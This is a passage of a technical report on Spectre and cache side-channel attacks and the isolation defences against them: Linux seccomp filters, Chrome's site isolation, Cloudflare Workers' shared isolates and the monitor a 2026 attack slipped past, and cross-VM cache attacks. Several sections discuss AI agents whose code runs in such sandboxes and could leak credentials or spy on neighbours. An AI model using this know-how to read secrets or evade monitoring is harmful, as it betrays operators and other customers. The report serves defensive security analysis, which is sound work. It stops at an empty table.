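Linux can't simply bar unprivileged programs from using classic BPF, as it does by default with eBPF, because sandboxes depend on it. The Linux feature seccomp uses classic BPF filters to limit which system calls a program may make. Docker and Chrome both use it, as Wiebing and Giuffrida note. Programs can install these filters without administrator rights, which lets a browser restrict its own parts but also gives an attacker a way to place code in the kernel. The two complete attacks in Training Solo used these filters, although the paper reports evidence that the faster one could work without them.

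Removing the filters would be a bad response because they keep a contained program away from large parts of the kernel, including bugs that could let it escape. For most operators, an escape is worse than a slow leak. The filters also let no forbidden system call through in VUSec's attack.

The attack makes it harder to judge a sandbox by counting its layers. If two layers each fail against one attack in a hundred, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in ten thousand gets past both. Against these attacks, the failures of a container and its system-call filter are related, because both rely on the same kernel and branch predictor. A leak from the kernel bypasses both at once, and in this case the filter mechanism supplied part of what the attacker needed. How much another layer helps depends on which attacks it stops and what it shares with the existing layers. A filter may help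 a lot against escapes but do nothing against leaks, or even make them slightly easier.

### Are the repairs failing?

Six successful attacks in under five years suggest that the repair doesn't work. Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich, who worked on Branch Privilege Injection, said in a SciTechDaily article that the series points to "fundamental flaws in the architecture". *SpecIBT* (2026), which proposes a defence with a mathematical proof, attributes the failures to implementation mistakes, poor tradeoffs between security and speed, unclear models of the attacker and overly optimistic assumptions. The Linux record has examples of most of these. Intel's mislabelled predictions were an implementation mistake. Leaving the branch history uncleared after 2022 was a poor tradeoff, and the belief that perfect isolation would suffice was too optimistic.

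The same record also supports a more reassuring account. University researchers found all six weaknesses and reported them to the vendors. Five led to new repairs for the processors on which the attacks had worked, and the sixth, Branch History Injection, led distributions to restrict access to eBPF. In May 2025 Intel stated that it knew of no real-world exploits of transient execution flaws. Intel has an interest in saying so, but nobody has produced a counterexample. The two attacks from 2026 are hundreds of times slower than those from 2024 and 2025. This may be because the repairs closed the easier routes, although the researchers used different techniques and may have had little reason to go faster once they had reached the password file.

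The reassuring account is right about known attacks but much less convincing about unpublished ones. An operator who installs updates has a repair for every leak in the table, and an attacker who only repeats published work will mostly fail on such a machine. But the code fragments that Wiebing and colleagues found in 2024 were in a kernel that most experts considered safe, and the race condition behind Branch Privilege Injection went unreported through six generations of Intel processors. During those periods, even a fully updated machine was vulnerable to anyone who already knew what the researchers later found.

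Four of the six attacks came from one group in Amsterdam, and the other two from ETH Zurich and MIT. Few people could do this work, so the researchers had a good chance of finding each flaw before an attacker did. AI agents with the same skills would help attackers find flaws sooner, though defenders could also use them to search for flaws before releasing a kernel or a chip.

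## Site isolation in web browsers

Web browsers run code from strangers while also displaying the user's email, bank pages and passwords. Almost every page contains JavaScript, which the browser downloads and runs as soon as the page opens, and advertisements and embedded videos add their own code. In 2018, Google's engineers began giving each website its own process in Chrome, a design called site isolation. It is the largest test so far of process isolation as a defense against Spectre.

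### How Chrome arranged pages before 2018

In the late 1990s, browsers ran everything in one process, according to *Site Isolation*, which Oskov and Reis presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2019. By the late 2000s, browsers had moved web pages into separate "renderer" processes with few privileges, while a more privileged browser process handled files and saved passwords. This made it harder for a malicious page to install software on the user's computer but did much less to protect one website from another.

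Reis (2018) explains in *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* that Chrome could use different processes for different tabs, but a page usually shared its process with any pop-up window it opened and any frame it contained. A frame is a page displayed inside another page, such as an advertisement or a payment form. An attacker's page could therefore embed a frame from the victim's mail site and end up in the same process as the victim's mail.

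Inside that process, only the browser's own software enforced the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website's code from reading another's data. Spectre variant 1 gets past software checks of this kind.

Google started work on site isolation years before Spectre, to protect against ordinary browser bugs. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) counts 94 bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018 that let one site access another's pages. Google could fix each of those bugs once somebody found it. Spectre made the project more urgent because it didn't need a bug in the browser.

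### Why the engineers gave up on stopping leaks inside a process

Browser makers first tried two less drastic defences, one of which was to make clocks less precise. Reis and colleagues, like Kocher and colleagues, doubted this defence, partly because a page can enlarge the timing difference until even an imprecise clock can detect it.

The other defence was to change the JavaScript compiler so that the code it produced could not read forbidden data during a wrong guess. The changes slowed some workloads by up to 15%, and researchers kept finding new variants that needed further changes. In variant 4, the processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished, and so briefly works with an old value. Röttger and Janc (2021), two security engineers at Google, quote Chrome's JavaScript team as calling effective protection against this variant "simply infeasible in software".

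The argument for site isolation is that the processor and operating system can't separate websites within a single process, because they have no information about which bytes belong to which site. They do enforce the boundaries between processes, which a browser can't do itself. Reis and colleagues therefore concluded that the browser should sort its untrusted code into processes and rely on the operating system and hardware to keep those processes apart.

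Where site isolation is on, Chrome restores the precise clocks and drops the compiler protections, which recovers the lost speed. These changes made leaks within a process easier, but Google accepted that because it expected an attacker's process to contain little worth stealing.

### How the design works

Chrome defines a site as the type of connection (such as https) plus the registered domain name. So google.co.uk and maps.google.co.uk belong to the same site, but example.com and example.net don't. The engineers could have separated pages by origin, a stricter unit that includes the full host name and is the basis of the same-origin policy. They decided against it because a page could change its origin while running so that it could work directly with another page under the same domain. Up to 13.4% of page loads did this, and separating pages by origin would have broken some of those websites.

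Isolating pages by site causes trouble where one company owns a domain and thousands of unrelated people publish under it, as at github.io. Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, maintains the Public Suffix List of such domains, and Chrome treats every name directly under a listed domain as a separate site. If a company has not added its domain to the list, Chrome treats all of its users' pages as one site.

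Embedded frames were the hardest part of site isolation. A page with four frames from four other sites now needs five processes instead of one. Each process draws only its own frames and passes the result to a separate process that assembles the page, so a site can't read what another site's frame displays. For each frame that belongs to another site, the process holds a placeholder that contains none of the frame's private data but can send it permitted messages through the browser process.

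Many browser features had relied on having the whole page in one process. The search feature, for example, used to look for a word in each frame in turn. Now the browser process has to combine results from several renderers without revealing to one site whether the word appeared in another site's frame. Printing, screen readers and developer tools needed similar work.

Separate processes were not enough, because web pages may load images and scripts from any site. A malicious page could request a bank's account data as if it were an image. The browser would fail to display it, but the data would already be in the attacker's process, where a Spectre attack could read it. Chrome therefore uses a feature called Cross-Origin Read Blocking to filter responses before they reach the renderer process. It holds back HTML, XML and JSON, which often carry private data.

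Web servers often label files wrongly, so the filter also checks the start of each response to confirm the label. It then blocks fewer than 1% of responses, compared with 20% if it relied on labels alone. When the filter can't confirm the format, it lets the response through, which keeps old websites working but weakens security. Images, video and scripts from other sites still enter the process.

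### What it cost

The work took five years. About 350 people contributed, and they added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files.

Site isolation added less overhead than the engineers had expected. In October 2018, Google compared large groups of Windows users with and without it. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each process was smaller, and median total memory rose only from 610 to 685 MB. The increase in memory ranged from about 9% to 13% across light and heavy users. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to begin appearing, partly because Chrome keeps a spare process ready. The overhead was much higher for some individual pages. One that needed ten processes used 89% more memory when the researchers loaded it on its own.

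Google turned on site isolation for desktop computers with Chrome 67 in May 2018, and by July it covered 99% of desktop users. Phones have less memory, and their users tend to have one active tab, so Chrome has fewer chances to let pages of the same site share a process. When site isolation reached Android in September 2019, it covered only sites where users log in with a password, according to Oskov and Reis.

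Protection against Spectre is not the only reason to accept site isolation's overhead. Google received nine reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy in the six months before the desktop launch and two in the six months after. Site isolation limited the damage from both of the later bugs. The numbers are small, but they suggest that process separation also helped against the ordinary bugs that had prompted the project.

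### What a malicious page could still read

Site isolation did not stop processors from executing instructions speculatively, and researchers have since built several attacks that read memory from inside a web page. The last column below assumes that the attacker already knows where the password is and reads every bit correctly the first time, so real thefts would take longer.

| Attack | Browser and processor | What it could reach | Leak rate | Time for a 16-character password |
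|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's demonstration, 2021 | Chrome, Intel Skylake | Part of the attacking page's own process | 1 kB/s | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Spook.js | Chrome, several Intel chips and Apple M1 | Other pages of the same site, or other extensions, in the same process | About 500 bytes/s | Under 0.1 seconds |
| iLeakage, 2023 | Safari, nine Apple devices | Any site that the attacking page opened | 23 to 35 bits/s | 4 to 6 seconds |
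| SLAP, 2025 | Safari, Apple M2 | Any site that the attacking page opened, but only text stored very close to the attacker's own | 0.384 bits/s | Over 5 minutes |
| FLOP, 2025 | Chrome, Apple M3 | Other pages of the same site | 0.30 bits/s | About 7 minutes |

Röttger and Janc, engineers at Google, published a working Spectre attack in March 2021 to persuade web developers that the risk was real. A less stable version read 8 kB/s, and one that used only very imprecise clocks read 60 bytes/s, so coarser timers had slowed the leak but not stopped it. The attack also worked on Apple's M1 chip without major changes. The demonstration did not take data from any other website. The engineers wrote that defences such as site isolation "don't prevent the exploitation of Spectre" but keep sensitive data out of the memory that an attacker can read.

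Google's demonstration could reach only a 4 GB portion of its process, and passwords and page contents often lie outside that portion. Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues removed this limit in *Spook.js*. They read the whole process in an unmodified copy of Chrome, with under 4% of the data wrong. On AMD processors, they showed only the core of the attack, in a modified browser.

Spook.js couldn't read data across sites, so the researchers looked for cases where Chrome treated pages controlled by different people as one site. With the agreement of their university's IT department, they put the attack on a personal web page and read one researcher's contact and bank details from the staff portal, which was open in another tab. Both addresses ended in the university's domain, so Chrome could put them in one process. On the blogging service Tumblr, they recovered a login that a password manager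 had filled in, because users' blogs shared a domain with the login page.

Browser extensions were exposed too. Chrome sometimes ran several extensions in one process, and a malicious extension with no special permissions read the master password from LastPass, a popular password manager.

The repairs changed which programs share a process. Google added an option to run extensions in separate processes. The researchers had also attacked Bitbucket, a code-hosting service, and its domain is now on the Public Suffix List. Agarwal and colleagues advise websites to serve user-written scripts from a domain that holds nothing else. Such repairs are quick and nearly free, but they depend on thousands of website owners knowing that they need them.

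Apple's Safari normally gave each tab its own process. But when a page opened another page through a script, Safari put the new page in the opener's process, even if it came from a different site. Kim, van Schaik and colleagues (2023) used this in *iLeakage* to read the contents of a Gmail inbox, text messages from a paired Android phone and a Google password that LastPass had filled in. The victim only had to visit the attacker's page and move the mouse over it. *iLeakage* also describes a way to tell cached data from uncached data without a clock, which further weakens the case for imprecise timers as a defence.

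The researchers had told Apple about the attack in September 2022. Apple's fix gives such pages a new process, and the researchers confirmed that the attack could then read only the attacker's own data. But when the attack became public in 2023, the fix was available only on Macs, was off by default and was unstable, according to SecurityWeek's *iLeakage Attack Exploits Safari to Steal Sensitive Data From Macs, iPhones*. Websites could also protect themselves by telling Safari to keep their pages separate, but only 2% of the 5,609 web addresses the researchers checked did so. SecurityWeek reported no evidence that anyone had used iLeakage outside the laboratory.

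**SLAP and FLOP.** Spectre exploits a processor's predictions of which instruction comes next. Apple's M2 and later chips also predict which memory address a program will read next, and the M3 and M4 predict what value a read will return. When either of these data predictions is wrong, the processor briefly computes with incorrect data.

*SLAP* (Kim, Genkin and Yarom) exploited the address guesses to recover the sender and subject line of a Gmail message in Safari. About 12% of the bits were wrong in its benchmark, though repeated readings can correct many of the errors. *FLOP* (Kim, Chuang and colleagues) exploited the value guesses, also in Safari, to recover a location history from Google Maps, inbox contents from Proton Mail and events from an iCloud calendar.

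In Chrome, the same flaw exposed only pages from the attacker's own site. The researchers found a target in Square, which hosts online shops under a shared domain. Square was missing from the Public Suffix List, so Chrome treated its shops as one site. A malicious shop could read a customer's billing address and the last four digits of their card from another shop's account page. In the benchmark, the attack misread nearly a fifth of the bits.

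A FLOP attack in Chrome remained within one site, while in Safari it could take data from any site that the attacking page opened. This comparison is probably the best evidence for site isolation, because Google designed the defence before anyone outside Apple had documented the load predictors in Apple's chips. A compiler change aimed at mispredicted branches would not have covered these predictors.

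Programs can already use a setting that turns off value prediction on the M3. FLOP reports that using it made Safari 4.5% slower on a browser benchmark. The setting doesn't affect address prediction. SLAP found only one control that does, and it cut the M2's score on a general benchmark by almost two thirds.

### Firefox and Safari in 2026

Firefox has followed Chrome's design. Agarwal and colleagues found that a test version from April 2021 already grouped pages by site in the same way, so it shared the weakness that Spook.js exploits, although they did not build the attack for Firefox. By 2025, SLAP listed Firefox alongside Chrome as having site isolation, but the rollout was still incomplete when VUSec published Branch Target Reuse in September 2026.

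Safari was further behind in 2025, when the SLAP and FLOP papers both reported that its public releases lacked site isolation, although Apple was working on it. Apple had not told the SLAP team when it would release fixes. It is unclear whether Apple has since finished adding site isolation.

An iPhone owner can't easily avoid the problem by installing another browser. According to Open Web Advocacy's *SLAP and FLOP*, Apple requires browsers on iOS to use WebKit, the engine inside Safari, so Chrome on an iPhone lacks the process design of Chrome on a laptop.

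### What site isolation depends on

Site isolation keeps secrets out of an attacker's process but does not stop the processor from executing speculatively, so its protection is only as strong as the boundary between processes. Reis and colleagues explicitly assume that the operating system's process boundary can be trusted, and they put attacks on other processes or the kernel outside the scope of their design.

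That assumption was already in doubt when they published. In 2019, researchers disclosed microarchitectural data sampling, a group of Intel flaws that could leak data from other processes and from the kernel. Reis and colleagues argue that the hardware and the operating system must deal with such flaws, through microcode updates and perhaps by not letting untrusted code share a core through SMT. The Intel microcode bug that Wikner reported in 2024 also weakened the boundary between processes, even though Chrome had asked Linux for extra protection.

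Reis and colleagues warn that databases and document editors, like browsers, may need rebuilding if they handle untrusted code or content next to private data. Cloudflare, by contrast, ran its customers' code without separate processes. Operators of AI agents also face the choice of whether to run untrusted code in a separate process. Some tools run the code a model writes inside the tool's own process, where passwords and access tokens for other services may also be in memory. Chrome's engineers abandoned roughly this arrangement in 2018, and the browser attacks suggest that a restricted language and imprecise clocks would not make it safe.

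Moving the credentials into another process deals with that problem with little effort. But an agent that compiles native code can still attempt the kernel attacks of 2022 to 2026, most of which nobody has shown working from a web page.

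## Cloudflare Workers, which ran customers' code without separate processes

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' small programs, also called Workers, in data centres around the world. A Worker might resize an image or reply to a chatbot's user. While Chrome gave each website its own process, Cloudflare put thousands of customers in one process and tried to make Spectre attacks too slow to be useful. In August 2026, researchers from Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh published an attack that got past those defences on the live service.

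### Why customers shared a process

Cloudflare wanted every customer's program to be available in every location, and some locations have room for only a few machines. Each machine therefore has to hold thousands of programs, most of which do very little. Varda, the engineer who led the project, estimated in his talk *Massive Multitenancy with V8 Isolates* that a container used 100 MB of memory and took half a second to start. A Worker needed less than 5 MB and 5 milliseconds.

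Customers write Workers in JavaScript or WebAssembly, a compact format that compilers can produce from other languages. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, runs each program in an "isolate" with its own area of memory. V8 stops a program from reaching outside its isolate, but all the isolates in a process share one set of page tables, so the processor enforced no boundary between customers, which is the situation where Spectre variant 1 works best.

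Cloudflare's *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020) says that giving every customer a separate process could easily multiply processor time by ten. Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues found in *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) that typical small Workers needed two to five times the memory and eight times the processor time when run in separate processes. One unusually demanding Worker needed 20% to 70% more memory and about 60% more processor time. Sharing a process therefore saves most when programs are small, and it would save much less for an AI agent's program that calculates for minutes.

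### Frozen clocks and a monitor

A Spectre attack has to measure time, and Cloudflare limits how Workers can do that. Since mid-2017, before Spectre was disclosed, the clock a Worker can read has not advanced while the Worker is computing. Cloudflare also banned multiple threads and shared memory, because a second thread that counts steadily can serve as a clock. Workers can't contain native code either, which could read the processor's own clock.

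Cloudflare knew that a Worker could still get the time from a remote computer. That time would be imprecise, but the imprecision would only slow an attack, as coarser timers do in browsers. Cloudflare argued that slowing an attack was still worthwhile because it gives the defender time to slow it further. If an attack takes days, for instance, restarting the software every day moves everything in memory and forces the attacker to search again. Cloudflare also ran free-plan customers' code in different processes from large companies' code.

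One defence was a monitor called Dynamic Process Isolation, which Cloudflare developed with Graz University of Technology. It used the processor's counts of events such as wrong branch predictions, which a Spectre attack causes in unusual numbers. When a Worker looked suspicious, Cloudflare moved it into its own process. Some false alarms were acceptable because an innocent Worker would keep running there with slightly more overhead.

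On the live service, the monitor flagged 0.61% of ordinary Workers and slowed the system by 2%. Schwarzl and colleagues had also tried a more detailed method that recorded individual branches, but it slowed the service by 50%.

### The estimate of 120 bits per hour

To test the other defences, the Graz researchers built a Spectre attack that leaked 120 bits, or 15 bytes, per hour. *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation against Spectre in the Cloud*, a 2022 version of the same work by Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, compares it with 13 other Spectre attacks. The fastest used native code and a precise clock and read about 4,400 bytes per second, roughly a million times as fast, so the restrictions on Workers had clearly slowed the attack.

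The estimate also relied on conditions that favored the attacker. The researchers ran a copy of the software on an otherwise idle computer, with the outside clock on the same machine. They assumed that the attacker knew where the secret was and that every attempt succeeded, although only 54% did in their tests. Under the default settings at the time, a Worker had 50 milliseconds of processor time per run, which was too short for the attack to work.

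In *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), a blog post with the same title as the paper, Cloudflare argued from these conditions that a real attack would probably be "too slow to be interesting". Such an attack, it said, would take days or weeks, and the contents of memory would probably change before it finished. Cloudflare also said it "did not feel comfortable relying on this argument as our defense", and it had already put the monitor into service.

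However, the monitor depended on the same argument. It needed time to collect evidence, which was safe only if an attack could leak almost nothing in the meantime. When the researchers tried to get past the monitor, the attack slowed to about 1 bit per hour. The monitor also caught every published demonstration they considered up to date, and the 2022 paper described it as "fully mitigating" Spectre attacks between customers. Those tests were good evidence about the attacks that existed at the time, but they couldn't show how fast a later attack would be. The 2021 paper had warned that a slow demonstration often needs only more engineering to become practical.

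### The attack on the live service

Schwarzl later joined Cloudflare and returned to the problem with a colleague there and three researchers from Edinburgh. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes their attack on the live service with all its defences on. The targets were Workers that the researchers had written themselves. The attack leaked up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16% accuracy. The researchers also stole a login token that they had placed in a second Worker.

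The 12 bits per second came from a simpler test, in which Cloudflare's engineers told the attacking program where to read. Schwarzl and colleagues report similar speed and accuracy for the token. They ran the experiments at night, when the machine's processors were 10% to 25% busy. During the day, the attack was slower and failed more often, but it was still possible.

The frozen clocks and the monitor failed to protect against Spectre attacks. Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used such an attack in the previous three years. This is mildly reassuring, but they do not explain how Cloudflare looked, and the monitor meant to detect such attacks had missed the researchers' own.

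The research dates from 2024 and early 2025, but in mid-August 2026, days before publication, Cloudflare still told customers in its online documentation that it and leading experts had been unable to make a remote timing attack work in production.

### Which assumptions were wrong

The estimate of 120 bits per hour was based on the best technique the Graz researchers had in 2019 and early 2020. Other researchers kept improving the underlying techniques, partly to attack browsers, and by 2024 those improvements far outweighed the effect of noise on a busy machine. The estimate was therefore not an upper limit, even though the test conditions favoured the attacker.

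Cloudflare had also relaxed a limit that helped make the first attack harmless. By the time of the new research, a paid Worker could use 30 seconds of processor time instead of 50 milliseconds, and Cloudflare has raised the limit again since.

The monitor moved a suspicious Worker only after its current run had ended, on the assumption that an attack would need many runs. That assumption was no longer safe once a single run could last for hours. Detection also depended on an attack producing different readings in the processor's counters from those of ordinary programs, which the attacks in the 2021 tests did but the new one did not.

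Schwarzl and Pedersen found it easy to get the attacking Worker into a particular victim's process, even though Cloudflare's network had tens of thousands of servers. The 2026 paper concludes that nobody can stop a program from learning the time if it is allowed to contact outside computers.

The table shows how much of the safety margin depended on the measured rate. The second row assumes the attacker must read 5,000 other bits to find the key, because Cloudflare had expected a search of hundreds or thousands of bits.

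| What the attacker reads | At 1 bit per hour | At 120 bits per hour | At 12 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key in a known place | 10.7 days | 2 hours 8 minutes | 21 seconds |
| The same key after a search | 219 days | 44 hours | 7 minutes |
| Everything it can in 24 hours | 3 bytes | 360 bytes | 130 kB |

A daily restart would interrupt the old attack, which leaked 120 bits per hour, before its search reached the key, but would come far too late to stop the new one, which leaks 12 bits per second. The monitor's designers had expected it to need about half a minute to recognise an attack. The old attack leaked 1 bit in that time, but the new one could leak 360, more than the whole 256-bit key. The new attack is 99.16% accurate, so a first reading would get about two of the key's bits wrong, but an attacker could read the key three times in about a minute and correct most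 errors.

Even at the old rate, an attacker who knew where a key was stored would have needed just over two hours to read it. The service's safety therefore depended on attackers having to search for the key, on noise, and on the limits on running time.

Encryption has a much larger safety margin than Cloudflare's defence, although Cloudflare had compared the two in 2020. An attacker could break encryption by trying every key, but this would take thousands or billions of years. Making that search 360 times faster is equivalent to shortening the key by eight or nine bits, and a 128-bit key would still be easily long enough. Cloudflare's margin against the leak was only days, and the same speedup eliminated it. A measured leak rate reflects the best attack built so far, so a defence that relies on it needs enough margin to withstand a much better one.

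### What the repairs limit

The attack worked by making the processor follow a full memory address of the attacker's choosing. In the memory holding a program's own data, the V8 sandbox replaces such addresses with short offsets, which can only point to places inside an 8 GiB region. Cloudflare gives each isolate its own region, but it first had to pay for changes to V8, which had required all the isolates in a process to share one.

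Schwarzl and colleagues confirmed on a local copy that the sandbox stops their attack. But V8's developers have not yet converted every kind of object, and the researchers expect other forms of Spectre may still work.

**Memory protection keys.** Page tables normally give every thread in a process the same access to memory. With memory protection keys, the processor labels each page with a number, and a thread can use only the pages whose numbers it currently holds. Switching between numbers is fast, so the processor can separate customers without the overhead of separate processes. Cloudflare began using the keys for this in September 2025.

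Current processors offer Cloudflare about 12 usable keys, far fewer than it has customers, which is why Schwarzl and colleagues dismissed the keys as impractical in 2021. If Cloudflare assigns them at random, two isolates have different keys in 11 cases out of 12, so the hardware blocks about 92% of attempts to read another customer's memory. In a process with 2,000 isolates, each would still share its key with about 166 others.

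Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that Cloudflare improved on this by assigning the keys in strict rotation. No two regions within 32 GiB of each other have the same key, and an attacker who has corrupted data inside one sandbox can reach no further than 32 GiB, so the hardware blocks all of the attacker's reads from other regions.

The 2026 paper describes this combination as complete coverage, but Schwarzl and Pedersen write that the keys are "not a complete answer" to Spectre. The more cautious view seems right, because full coverage depends on the sandbox keeping every access within range, and the sandbox is unfinished. An attacker who can run their own machine code can also disable the keys. Cloudflare accepts only JavaScript and WebAssembly, so an attacker there would need another bug in V8 to do this. An agent allowed to compile and run native code inside a shared process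 would not need that bug.

**Better detection.** The monitor no longer waits for a program to finish, and Cloudflare is investigating more signals it could use. The researchers disagree slightly about how much this can achieve. Schwarzl and Pedersen call the failure a limitation in how Cloudflare had built the monitor, while the 2026 paper, which they both co-wrote, calls it a fundamental limitation of this kind of detection. Hardware protection has the advantage of not needing to recognise an attack to block it.

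The 2026 paper also discusses keeping secrets out of the shared process. A research system called LeakLess stores passwords and tokens in a separate process, or on another machine, and adds them to outgoing requests when needed. Developers have to mark each secret by hand, and the requests a Worker handles may contain private data that nobody has marked.

### The same isolates for AI agents' code

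Cloudflare now sells its isolates as a place to run code that AI agents write. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (March 2026), Varda, Pai and Gupta say that an isolate starts about 100 times faster than a container and usually runs on the same thread as the Worker that created it. They acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, and list the memory keys among several extra layers of protection.

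A developer can cut the agent's code off from the internet, which also removes the outside clock that the 2026 attack used. Another option is to keep passwords outside the isolate and have Cloudflare add them to outgoing requests. Both options protect developers from their own agents, but they protect other customers less, because a customer who wanted to attack others would leave internet access on.

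## Cache attacks between virtual machines in public clouds

Most cloud companies separate customers more strictly than Cloudflare did, giving each one a virtual machine or at least a container. Customers on the same machine may still share the processor's last-level cache, and researchers have used it from one virtual machine to steal encryption keys from another. Unlike Spectre or the L1TF attacks on Google's and Amazon's clouds, these attacks need no processor flaw. But, like the timing attacks known before 2018, they reveal a secret only when the victim program's memory accesses depend on that secret, as they often did in encryption software.

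### How a shared cache reveals a key

GnuPG, a program for encrypting email and files, supports the ElGamal method, in which decryption involves raising a large number to a secret power. Older versions processed the secret exponent one binary digit at a time, squaring the running result for every digit and then, if the digit was 1, multiplying the result by the original number. If the exponent is 13, or 1101 in binary, the program squares and multiplies for each of the first two digits, only squares for the third, and squares and multiplies for the fourth. Anyone who learns the order of these steps can work out the exponent, because a multiplication follows the squaring only when the digit is 1.

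The cache can reveal that order. It is divided into many small compartments, called sets, and each block of memory can go into only one of them. An attacker on the same processor fills a set with its own data, then repeatedly times its reads of that data to learn whether another program has pushed any of it out. If the victim's squaring instructions belong in that set, the attacker sees slow reads at each squaring, and a longer gap between them means that the program also multiplied. This method, called Prime+Probe, requires the attacker to read only its own memory.

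### The experiments from 2009 to 2024

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) showed that a customer of Amazon's EC2 cloud could get onto the same physical machine as a chosen target. *Cross-VM Side Channels and Their Use to Extract Private Keys* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2012) then showed, in a laboratory, that one virtual machine could extract a key from another. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* (Liu, Yarom and colleagues, 2015) showed that this could be done without the attacker's code running on the victim's core. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated an attack on containers in Google Cloud Run, a public service that runs customers' code on demand.

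| Experiment | Platform | Target | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ristenpart and colleagues | Amazon EC2 | A place on the victim's machine | One round of 20 virtual machines | Success in 12 of 30 trials |
| Zhang and colleagues | Laboratory machine with the Xen hypervisor | GnuPG's ElGamal key | 6 hours, or 45 hours with a stricter scheduler | Fewer than 10,000 possible keys left to try |
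| Liu and colleagues | Laboratory machines with Xen and VMware | GnuPG's ElGamal key | 27 minutes on a server, 12 on a desktop, plus 10 minutes of an expert's work | Key recovered in five tests on each machine |
| Zhao and colleagues | Google Cloud Run | One-time signing secrets in OpenSSL | 19 seconds on average, once on the victim's machine | A signal from 47 of 52 victims; a median of 81% of the secret bits |

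Amazon's cloud was easy to map in 2009. Its internal network addresses followed a regular pattern that gave clues to where a virtual machine was running, and Amazon tended to put machines started at about the same time on the same servers. A small virtual machine cost $0.10 an hour, so a round of 20 cost about $2. Ristenpart and colleagues also tried the cruder approach of starting 1,785 virtual machines over 18 days without aiming at any particular victim. These ran on 78 physical machines, which they shared with 141 of 1,686 web servers, or 8.4%. A larger pool of physical machines would presumably have cost more to search.

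Researchers who had placed a virtual machine on the same physical server as another customer's could estimate how much traffic that customer's website received. On a laboratory copy of Amazon's set-up, they could also detect when someone pressed a key in the other virtual machine, missing about 5% of keystrokes. Their measurements were too coarse to recover an encryption key.

Zhang and colleagues got finer measurements from a small cache inside the core, so attacker and victim had to take turns on that core. They exploited how Xen allocated processor time to interrupt the victim often enough. It helped that the victim decrypted messages constantly and that other work kept the remaining cores busy, which made the two virtual machines share a core more often. The attack still took 300 million measurements, and the researchers had to piece the key together from a few hundred error-prone fragments,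 much as biologists assemble DNA.

Stanford University's announcement of a talk on the 2015 work, *Last-level cache side-channel attacks are practical*, lists two precautions that virtualisation companies recommended at the time. One was to keep customers who don't trust each other from sharing a core, which blocks the 2012 attack. The other was to keep them from sharing memory, which hypervisors could let them do to save space when both had loaded the same library. Yarom and Falkner had shown in 2014 that shared memory allowed a more precise attack, Flush+Reload, which they used to take keys from GnuPG.

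Liu and colleagues got past both precautions because all the cores on a chip share the last-level cache. On the Intel processors of the time, that cache also held a copy of everything in each core's private caches. When the attacker pushed one of the victim's cache lines out of the shared cache, the processor removed it from the private caches too, so the attacker could detect the victim's next use of it. Liu and colleagues had not tried the attack in a real cloud or with other programs disturbing the cache. Zhao and colleagues recount that another team took RSA keys on Amazon's cloud in the same year.

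### Noise and new cache designs

Neither 2015 attack would work unmodified on the cloud that Zhao and colleagues studied. Intel had redesigned its server caches, so the shared cache no longer held a copy of everything in the private ones. Some container services had stopped offering the large memory pages that made the right cache set easier to find. Customers' containers often stayed on one machine for only a few minutes, and activity from other customers on the same machine made cache measurements noisy.

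The processors most common in Cloud Run had 57,344 sets in the shared cache, and an attacker who didn't know which one to watch had to prepare to watch them all. The best earlier methods took 10 to 24 times as long on Cloud Run as on a quiet machine. Preparing the whole cache with them would have taken at least 14.6 hours, by which time the victim would usually no longer be running there. New methods cut this to 2.4 minutes. The researchers dealt with the redesigned cache by watching a shared directory that records what the private caches hold, and they identified the victim by the regular rhythm of its calculations.

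The attackers therefore needed a great deal of research to overcome noise and redesign, but the resulting attacks did not take much time. Amazon had dismissed attacks of this kind as impractical in its EC2 security documentation, and Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper partly to refute this claim. They tested only Google's service, but they expect the methods to work on any Intel server with the same cache design, possibly including Amazon's and Microsoft's.

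However, the victim that Zhao and colleagues attacked was much weaker than an up-to-date service, because it signed messages with an already obsolete version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, called a nonce, and an attacker who learns parts of several nonces can calculate the permanent signing key. Zhao and colleagues recovered an average of 68% of the nonce bits, with about 3% of those wrong, but did not report recovering the full key. They also knew where the vulnerable code was in the library and could make the victim sign by sending it requests. In a separate test, working without that knowledge of the library increased the time needed to find the right cache set from 6 seconds to 3 minutes and reduced the success rate from 94% to 74%.

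The 19 seconds don't include the time needed to get onto the same machine as the victim. The same group had published a method for that earlier. An AI agent that can compile code in a container has roughly the access that the spying program had on Cloud Run. But with only one container it can't choose its neighbours, so it can only spy on whoever happens to share its machine. To target a particular victim, it would need permission to start many containers or virtual machines, and an operator can withhold that permission.

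Research since 2024 has not solved the problem. *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Morgan, Horowitz and others whose title describes preparing the last-level cache for attack "in the blink of an eye". *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a related leak between graphics processors, which share the host's memory even when each has its own cache. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, still lists cache attacks as a serious threat to shared clouds. It also calls them a possible way to escape a virtual machine, which confuses leaking data with running code outside the virtual machine.

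### Messages between cooperating virtual machines

Two cooperating programs can send far more data through a cache than a spy program can steal through it. In the best-known example, *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), Maurice, Weber and colleagues ran a remote login session between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud entirely through the shared cache.

| Covert channel | Platform | Rate | Errors | Time to send 1 MB |
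|---|---|---|---|---|
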